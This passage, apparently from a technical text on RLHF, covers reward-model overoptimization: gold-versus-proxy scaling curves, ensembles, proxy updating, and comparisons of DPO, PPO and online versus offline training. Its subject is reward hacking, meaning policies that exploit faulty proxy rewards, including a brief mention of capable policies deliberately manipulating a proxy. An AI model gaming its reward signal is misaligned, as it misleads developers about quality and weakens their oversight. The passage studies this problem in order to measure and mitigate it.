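Running a separate experiment for every n would waste most of the responses, so Gao and colleagues used an estimate that needs fewer of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain it in detail in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The researcher draws one large batch, sorts it by proxy score and works out how often each response would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n. Suppose a batch of three has gold scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, in rising order of proxy score. For n = 1, the expected gold score is the average, 0.43. For n = 2, there are three possible pairs.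 The second response has the highest proxy score in one pair and the third response in two, so the expected gold score is (0.9 + 2 × 0.3)/3 = 0.5. For n = 3, the third response always has the highest proxy score, so the expected gold score is 0.3.

The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in small steps to raise its proxy score. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs, so how far a policy moved depended mainly on how long it was trained.

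### Why every policy needs two scores

Gao and colleagues recorded a proxy score and a gold score for each policy. In one of their examples, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" under best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Response that best-of-n kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
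| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises from row to row because best-of-n selects for it. Anyone who saw only that column would conclude that the tornado was a much better answer than the sponge. The gold scores for a single question vary irregularly, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. Much also depends on how quality is defined, since the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, even though the sponge is the usual answer to the riddle.

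The gold score alone would not be enough either. If it stops rising, the optimizer may have failed to raise the proxy score, or it may have raised the proxy score while the proxy stopped tracking quality. Researchers need both scores to tell which happened. They can address the first problem with better training, and the second by stopping earlier or building a better reward model.

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the scores, the proxy–gold gap, as the extent to which the policy has exploited the proxy. As with Anthropic's held-out scores, a growing gap doesn't by itself mean quality is falling. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the proxy was a score against a written list of criteria, and the gold score measured performance on medical questions from outside the training distribution. Both rose at first. Around step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to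 fall, while the proxy kept rising, to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

The proxy can also rank policies incorrectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with a handful of possible outputs, in which every quantity has an exact value. Optimizing one faulty proxy led to a policy with a proxy reward of 0.79 and a true reward of 0.60. Optimizing another led to a higher proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04, far below the starting policy's 0.31.

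### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. They found that these formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage that builds up with distance. Both coefficients vary with the method and the proxy.

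The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) With illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400. The score then declines slowly. It is still 1.16 at n = 60,000, and it would take about 200 billion responses per prompt to bring it back to 0.

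The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β log d. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at about 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It returns to 0 at about 148 nats. These coefficients are only illustrative, so the heights of the two peaks aren't evidence that one method is better.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted gold scores in a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, but they did not run a comparable test of its predictions. This formula can't be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, so it is safer to use it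 as a summary of the range they observed. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest explanation of overoptimization, that the proxy is just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, as in the earlier calculation with two reward models, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the kind of responses used to train the proxy. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They associate α with ordinary noise and β with these failures on unfamiliar responses. Their explanation fits the shape of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

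### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size and only β changed. Even modest changes in β matter because it appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak gold score. Reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above would raise the peak from about 1.8 to 3.1.

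The amount of preference data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and data, and found weak support for this. Coste and colleagues later found a counterexample among proxies of the same size, where the one with the highest held-out loss showed no overoptimization but others with lower losses did.

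Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for the best gold score achievable with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the peak gain followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

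Their theory also accounts for the role of √KL. It assumes that the gold rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy allowed a KL divergence of K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good its proxy is, and the number of comparisons imposes a separate ceiling that grows with √(log M). Extra divergence stops being useful once K is large relative to log M, so the distance a developer can usefully let the policy move grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. The experimental results support the slow growth better than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, and the square root fitted clearly better only for larger proxies.

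Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. They didn't observe the larger policy finding the proxy's mistakes sooner, which might have seemed likely, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

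### What KL divergence does and doesn't measure

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, policies reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence from the initial policy, but no measurably higher gold score. In their runs, the gold score depended only on that divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

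The penalized runs had a higher curve when proxy reward was plotted against KL divergence, but they weren't any better by the gold score. If this result holds more widely, it affects how researchers should compare training methods, because a higher curve on this plot is a natural way to show that a method is better.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized a policy. Doubling n in best-of-n adds only about 0.7 nats, because the method picks among responses that the starting policy already produces. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore used much more KL to reach the same proxy score. KL can also become large without any optimization, for example if a policy changes its choice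 between equally good synonyms, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect on quality.

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence was still useful within a single method and set-up because it gave smooth curves and consistent peaks.

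### What the gold model leaves out

Real raters introduce a kind of error that a gold model doesn't, because their labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters had rewarded the appearance of grasping, so a proxy that reproduced their labels perfectly would have rewarded it too. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this kind of error the experiment's main limitation.

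They also warn that the reward models may be too similar. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 networks, so they may share the kind of errors that Anthropic couldn't rule out in its split experiments. In this design, such errors would be counted as quality in the gold score. A GPT-3 network may also find another GPT-3 network easier to imitate than people. For both reasons, the gold curve could peak later than a curve based on human judgement.

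Most of the experiments used one set of prompts, although the researchers saw similar results in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. They also say that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for policies that are. The shape of the curves is therefore more likely to carry over to other settings than the numbers are, so developers shouldn't treat 6 or 20 nats as a general safety limit.

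### Reward model ensembles

Researchers can use a gold model to test remedies for overoptimization. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles, in which several reward models score every response. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's public 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Because human raters often disagree, they also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

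They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five proxies give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another response 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.5. The second response has the higher mean, 2.1 to 2.0, because of one extreme score. The first ranks higher by the lowest score, 1.9 to 1.4, and by the variance-penalised mean with λ = 0.5, 2.0 to 1.4.

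In best-of-n experiments up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three ensembles ended with higher gold scores than single proxies, by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it. These percentages depend on where the gold scale's zero is, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the lowest-score rule beat single proxies on 58.3% of comparisons and the mean beat them on 57.8%. By that measure, most of the benefit came from having five proxies and very little from the cautious rule.

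Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The design probably makes ensembles look more effective than they would be with human labellers. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and random mistakes affect differently trained proxies in different ways, which an ensemble can detect. Human labellers also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and all five proxies would share those.

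The study is also a partial replication. With open models, Coste and colleagues found the same general effects of proxy size and amount of data. But they had trouble seeing overoptimization under best-of-n without the label noise, possibly because they didn't have enough computing power for a larger n. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

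### Updating the proxy as the policy moves

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Anthropic and Meta did. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is k times the score for a distance of d/k:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

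In the earlier example, dividing a distance of 4.5 into four rounds would raise the gold score from about 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail when the rounds become short enough.

New data doesn't make the next proxy harder to exploit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict an expert model's scores and was regularly updated. The updates restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimized each new version within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust.

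Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to update the proxy without new labels. They retrain it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. If one response in a pair has become twice as probable and the other three times as probable, the pair's weight is 2 × 3 = 6. PPO then continues with the retrained proxy, and the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of the current round instead of the original policy.

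The experiment used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series as the gold model. It labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies by comparing their summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. In one set of runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a single random seed, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the new method had 71.7%. The averages over three seeds were 62.9% and 73.6%, so the improvement doesn't seem to be luck.

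It is less clear that the reweighting caused the gain. In the single-seed runs, PPO with the original proxy and only the new KL penalty reached 67.5%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Because raw weights can vary enormously, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns even a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007, which leaves little of the correction. A stronger weighting did not do consistently better.

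The win rates measure agreement with the gold model, since the same model supplied the labels and the final judgements. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, in both roles, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the Skywork model. Using one model to supply the labels and an unrelated one to judge the results would have been a stronger check, because it could have shown whether the policy had merely learned preferences specific to the labelling model.

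### Choosing and checking a gold model in 2026

Good reward models are now public, so almost any research group can run this kind of experiment. The comparison only makes sense if the gold model is more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used the same Skywork model as the gold model for policies and proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but switched to GPT-4.1 nano for 2.8 and 3 billion. When the gold model changes between sizes, the results can show whether a method helps at each size but not how its benefit changes with size.

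*Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses two gold models, built on language models from different companies, and adds judges from a family unrelated to the policies. The gold models' scores correlate at 0.925 on reference outputs. This is reassuring for ordinary responses, but the models may agree less on the strange responses that heavy optimization produces. Both belong to the Skywork series and may have learned some of the same errors, so the unrelated judges are a better safeguard than a second gold model.

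For a creative writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. By the gold model's ratings, the proxies that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight settings.

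The researchers then had a larger model from the same Qwen3 family compare the policies' best outputs in two of those settings. It preferred the policies trained with immediate answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking. The gold model also answered immediately, and Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured policies whose proxies shared its tendencies. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A judge that reads one pair of stories at a time cannot detect such repetition, which a person reading ten of the stories would notice.

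Aouad and colleagues leave testing their results against human preferences to future work. Such a test could be fairly cheap, because it wouldn't have to reproduce the whole curve. Raters could compare the policy with the highest gold score to a later policy from the same run. If raters truly preferred one of them 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would be enough to detect the preference four times out of five. If they preferred the later policy, the gold score would have peaked too early, and a developer who relied on it would have stopped training too soon.

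## Ranking training methods with a reward that stands outside them

Researchers also use fixed rewards to compare whole training methods. Training logs aren't enough for this because PPO logs contain scores from a proxy reward model, DPO logs contain a classification loss on stored preference pairs, and the two numbers have no common scale. Part of the original evidence for DPO came from scoring it and its rivals with the same explicit reward, even though DPO doesn't need an explicit reward model for training.

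### The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues gave each method the same simple task of continuing a movie review so that it sounded positive. The true reward was the score from a public sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model designed for reading text rather than writing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, on IMDb reviews. They then had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long. They formed all six possible pairs of continuations for each opening, giving 150,000 pairs in total, and counted the continuation with the higher classifier score as the winner of each pair.

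DPO trained directly on the preference pairs. PPO needed a proxy reward model, so the researchers trained one on the same pairs, starting from GPT-2-large. They also ran PPO with the classifier's own scores as the reward, and called this version PPO-GT (for "ground truth"). For comparison, they included a method that imitates the preferred responses and another that raises the probability of the preferred responses while lowering that of the rejected ones.

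The experiment had 22 runs, most of which differed in how far the policy could move from the reference policy. DPO's β ranged from 0.05 to 5, and PPO's target KL divergence from 3 to 12 nats. Every 100 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer a set of test prompts and recorded its average true reward and KL divergence. They plotted each checkpoint, and a method's highest points across the range of KL values formed its frontier. DPO had the highest frontier at every KL value, above both ordinary PPO and PPO-GT.

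The earlier example with two responses shows why the graph needs both axes. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the mean reward from 0.88 to 0.98, but it also raises the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.60 nats. Both policies are optimal for their β, so the higher reward comes from a weaker penalty, not a better method. With two such prompts, a policy that raises the probability of the better response to 98% on one and leaves it at 50% on the other has a mean reward of 0.74 and a mean KL divergence of 0.30 nats. A policy that raises it to 88% on both has a mean reward of 0.88 at almost the same divergence, so the method that produced the first policy is worse.

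PPO-GT had a lower frontier than DPO, which points to a failure of optimization. In theory, the two methods aim at the same optimum. PPO-GT should have done at least as well, because it was trained on the true reward, including the size of every difference, whereas DPO learned only which continuation scored higher. Rafailov and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf version of PPO-GT and one that they tuned further, but someone with more experience of PPO might have closed the gap. The graph therefore compares two optimizers as one team ran them, on a task with short texts.

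The vertical axis showed true reward, so DPO's lead can't be a gain in proxy reward alone, which is what Gao and colleagues saw when they added a KL penalty.

### One loss, trained online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found an advantage for training with an explicit proxy. They compared online with offline training, which is a narrower question than whether DPO beats PPO. An offline method learns from a fixed set of responses, as DPO usually does. An online method keeps generating new responses from the current policy and needs something to label them. The researchers used the same loss for both, so that the source of the responses would be the main difference.

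The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO. Let h be how much training has raised the log-probability of the winning response, minus how much it has raised that of the losing one. IPO minimizes

(βh − 1/2)²

With the default β of 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest when the gap h is 5, which means the odds of the winner over the loser have grown about 148-fold. If the gap widens further, IPO's loss rises again, while DPO's keeps falling.

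Following the design of Gao and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained it on human comparisons and used it to relabel the training pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a 770-million-parameter proxy on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore had the same information from the gold model.

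The researchers measured quality by using the gold model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts. They plotted the win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy. For both methods, the win rate rose and then fell. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

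Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain this result. Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for the online method but pooled the offline results across learning rates, values of β and training lengths, which gave the offline method more chances to reach a high peak. A more serious limit is that the test prompts came from the training data, so the study doesn't show how either method performs on new prompts.

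Because the reward model used for evaluation stayed fixed, the researchers could change one part of the training at a time to look for the cause of online training's advantage. They saved every response from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved data. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the order, the new policy did little better than an ordinary offline one, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The advantage therefore depended on training with responses that suited the policy's current stage, as well as on having varied responses.

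Better responses didn't help much either. When both responses in every pair came from a strong online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better, probably because they covered text that the policy was likely to write. The gap between offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. With a simpler loss that only imitated the winners, offline training still trailed online training on most of the datasets but did about as well on Chatbot Arena.

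### Policies that choose well and write badly

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier by picking whichever of two responses has the higher implicit reward. Tang and colleagues suspected that offline policies might write worse responses because they were poor classifiers.

They found almost the reverse. On the relabelled pairs, offline policies agreed with the gold model 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate, so it would not have been a reliable way to choose the policy that wrote the best responses.

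The probabilities of the stored responses help explain this. Suppose the winner and loser each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the winner to 2% and the loser to 0.1%. The policy now classifies the pair correctly by a wide margin, but 17.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. The pair contains no information about whether those responses are better or worse. In the experiments, the winners' average log-probability fell under every method, and most under offline training.

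An online policy has a different difficulty as a classifier, because its training pairs change whenever the policy does and it never has long to learn one fixed set. But the pairs always contain text the policy currently writes, so training acts directly on its output. The gold model could measure this effect because it scored new responses, while the accuracy test used only stored ones.

Neither kind of policy was close to the theoretical optimum. If the gold model's preferences follow a consistent ranking, an optimal policy should be able to tell which of its own responses the gold model prefers. None of the policies did this significantly better than chance.

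### Which method wins when the models are limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) explain why neither method should win everywhere. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so that only the limits of the networks matter. A network of a given design can represent only some reward functions or policies, and if it can't represent the correct one, the model is misspecified.

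The paper defines the quality of a policy, V, as the value of the usual RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, calculated with the true reward r* that generated the preferences. RLHF and DPO can be compared on this measure because r* is separate from both RLHF's learned reward model and DPO's implicit reward. Which method produces the better policy depends on which network, the reward model or the policy, is too limited.

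| | Reward model can represent r* | Reward model cannot represent r* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The upper right result follows because RLHF, unlike DPO, gets all its information through a faulty reward model. When both networks have exactly the same limits, RLHF and ordinary DPO tie again, though online DPO can beat them.

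RLHF's advantage in the lower left cell is less obvious. With the right reward, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest V among those the network can represent. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, and that policy may not have the highest V. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that the policy DPO finds also depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

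In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the mean reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the policy can't favour both.

Suppose β = 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO fits these comparisons by making the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by 1, which requires θ = 0.5. The probability of the first response rises to 51%, that of the second and best response falls to 19%, and the mean reward drops to 0.88. DPO has made the policy worse, even with unlimited, correctly generated preferences. The loss does not show this decline, because the policy predicts the common comparison perfectly.

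If most comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have chosen θ = −0.25, and the mean reward would have risen to 1.09. RLHF with the true reward would choose a θ of about −0.33 and reach 1.13, whatever the mixture of pairs. A researcher who tested both methods on only one of these datasets could overgeneralize about DPO from the result.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A reward model has to judge only finished responses, but a policy writes one token at a time, so at each token it has to represent how good the rest of the response is likely to be. This is harder to learn because it depends on both the reward and what the reference policy tends to write next.

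They also argue that reward models learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. In a constructed task with two-token responses, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, compared with 1,000 for d. But the faster rate requires a search for the relevant features that would take a lot of computation in practice. An estimator that needs less computation has a guarantee of √((k log d)/n). The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only once n is at least roughly d², and with that much data this estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theoretical case for practical reward models is therefore less complete than the comparison of (k log d)/n with d/n suggests.

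In an experiment with 774-million-parameter GPT-2 models, Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing half its layers and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. A separate harmlessness model provided the true reward. As the theory predicts, RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited and lost to it when only the reward model was limited.

They interpret the DPO paper's sentiment experiment as another case of a weak reward model, because PPO's reward model started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. This could explain the result for ordinary PPO but not for PPO-GT, which used the true reward and still had a lower frontier than DPO. Their theory assumes perfect optimization, which PPO-GT evidently didn't achieve.

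### When the judge favours one method

For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues had no true reward, so they used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its judgments against people's. The check shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge. They compared three sets of summaries with those from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. Temperature controls how randomly a policy picks its words. The table gives the share of comparisons that each set won against PPO.

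| Policy | Human raters | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Starting policy, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

People preferred DPO to PPO, but GPT-4 with the simple prompt rated PPO higher. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this prompt led GPT-4 to score longer, more repetitive summaries higher than people did, so they used the other prompt for their main results. That choice was reasonable, but it changed which method ranked higher and would have been hard to defend without the human ratings. Even the better prompt underrated the starting policy by 11 points.

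An overall agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. In the DPO comparisons, the simple prompt agreed with the human raters 70% of the time and the concise prompt only 67%. But a ranking depends on whether the disagreements cancel out. The figures imply that the simple prompt chose PPO where the raters chose DPO in about 20% of comparisons, and did the reverse in only about 10%. The concise prompt disagreed with the raters slightly more often, but its disagreements were much more evenly balanced.

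Reward models can cause the same kind of bias. A judge that shares data or architecture with one method's proxy may also share its mistakes, and PPO training favors responses that exploit them. DPO trains on the same labels but has no separate proxy that would repeat these mistakes when scoring new responses, so it may gain less from them.

This bias probably doesn't explain DPO's success in the sentiment experiment. The judge and PPO's proxy had different architectures, RoBERTa and GPT-2-large. PPO-GT trained on the judge's own scores, which should have favored it, and still did worse than DPO. The judge measured only sentiment, though, so a policy could have scored well with positive but dull text.

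Tang and colleagues' experiment is more exposed to this bias because the judge, the proxy and the policies were all T5 models from Google, and the online method, which used the proxy, won. The shuffled recordings contained the proxy's labels for the online policy's own responses, so an offline policy trained on them could learn any errors that the proxy shared with the judge. It still did worse on most of the datasets, which suggests that a resemblance between proxy and judge wasn't the main cause of the online method's win. The baseline policy is another possible source of bias, since the researchers had trained it online against the judge. Comparing online and offline policies directly at the same KL divergence would avoid the need for a baseline.

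The same model can supply both the training reward and the final scores. Shi and colleagues used a harmlessness model this way when they tested RLHF with a strong reward model. This is a fair test of their theory, which assumes a perfect reward model, but it would be a poor guide to which method people would prefer, because only RLHF had trained on the model that scored the results.

To measure the effect of a shared architecture, researchers could train online and offline policies on the same human comparisons, using proxies from two model families, and then score every policy with judges from both families. The judges would be trained on a separate set of comparisons. With invented numbers, online training's lead in win rate might be as follows.

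| | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy from family A | 9 points | 5 points |
| Proxy from family B | 4 points | 8 points |

Online training's lead averages 8.5 points when the families match and 4.5 when they don't, so the match adds about 4 points, and online training would still be ahead without it. If the lead disappeared whenever the families differed, the judge would have caused the original ranking. The same design can test the effect of shared data if two halves of the comparisons replace the two families.

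Crossing can't detect an error common to both families, such as a preference for length. To detect one, researchers need people to compare the methods' responses at similar KL divergences, and they need to calculate the judge's error separately for each method. They can also repeat the comparison with responses of similar length. Response order matters too. Tang and colleagues randomized the order during training, but their preference models still had a slight bias towards one position. Online training easily exploited this bias, so they ran each comparison in both orders.

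Some tasks have an answer key, so they can be scored without a reward model's errors. Gopalan and colleagues used one to test AuxDPO, their modified version of DPO, which adds an adjustable number for each training response to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model got 25.4% right, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The answer key doesn't depend on how either method defines a good response, but it measures only whether the model chose the correct option.

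## Scoring policies by their own implicit rewards

Most tasks have no answer key, and a team that trains with DPO has no explicit reward model either. But it can calculate each policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), for any response, using the probabilities from the policy and its reference policy. Scoring each policy by its own implicit reward can't rank the policies, because every policy gets the highest possible score on the usual objective under that reward.

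### Why every policy wins under its own reward

Suppose we use policy A's implicit reward, r_A, to score some policy π, and subtract the usual KL penalty:

E_π[r_A] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E_π[log(A/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)] = β E_π[log(A/π)] = −β KL(π ‖ A)

The reference policy cancels. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so A scores exactly 0 and every other policy scores less. The proof doesn't depend on how A was trained or whether its responses are good. It relies only on a policy being exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, a fact that *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also uses.

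For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Policy A gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and policy B gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A fixed reward model scores the responses 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Policy | Penalized score under A's implicit reward | Penalized score under B's implicit reward | Mean fixed reward | KL from the reference |
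|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.21 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each policy scores 0 under its own implicit reward and −0.21 under the other's, so the implicit rewards provide no reason to choose either. A scores 0.15 higher under the fixed reward, and the KL penalty doesn't change this lead because both policies are equally far from the reference.

Dropping the penalty makes self-scoring worse, because the score is then β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. This is 0.20 for both A and B. A third policy, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, would score 0.46 under its own implicit reward, even though it usually produces the worst response and has a mean fixed reward of only 0.15.

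### Freezing one policy as the judge

A researcher could instead freeze A and the reference policy and use r_A to score all the other policies. They would then share a common measure, provided that A itself stayed out of the comparison. Rearranging the proof shows what this measure rewards:

E_π[r_A] = β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ A)]

Among policies at the same KL divergence from the reference, r_A gives the highest score to the one closest to A. An explicit reward model also favours policies close to its own optimum, but that optimum may be much better than any policy the developers have trained so far. The optimum for r_A is A itself, including its mistakes, so a policy that corrected those mistakes at the same divergence would score lower than A.

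A frozen implicit reward can still help improve A. Without the KL penalty, a policy that always wrote the first response would have a mean r_A of 0.59, compared with 0.20 for A. Developers can therefore sample several responses from a policy, rank them by its implicit reward and train on the ranked responses. This works to the extent that A's probabilities have moved in the right direction.

Choosing which policy to freeze is also hard. The policy that generates the best responses may be poor at telling better responses from worse ones, as the online policies were in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

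Low training loss isn't a reliable guide either. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three responses in which a policy can minimize the DPO loss by never producing the second response and dividing probability between the other two in almost any proportion. A policy that divides it 90/10 and one that divides it 10/90 would both fit the comparisons perfectly, but they would rank those two responses differently when used as judges. An explicit reward model also has to extrapolate beyond its data, though it does so differently.

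### How RewardBench scored DPO models

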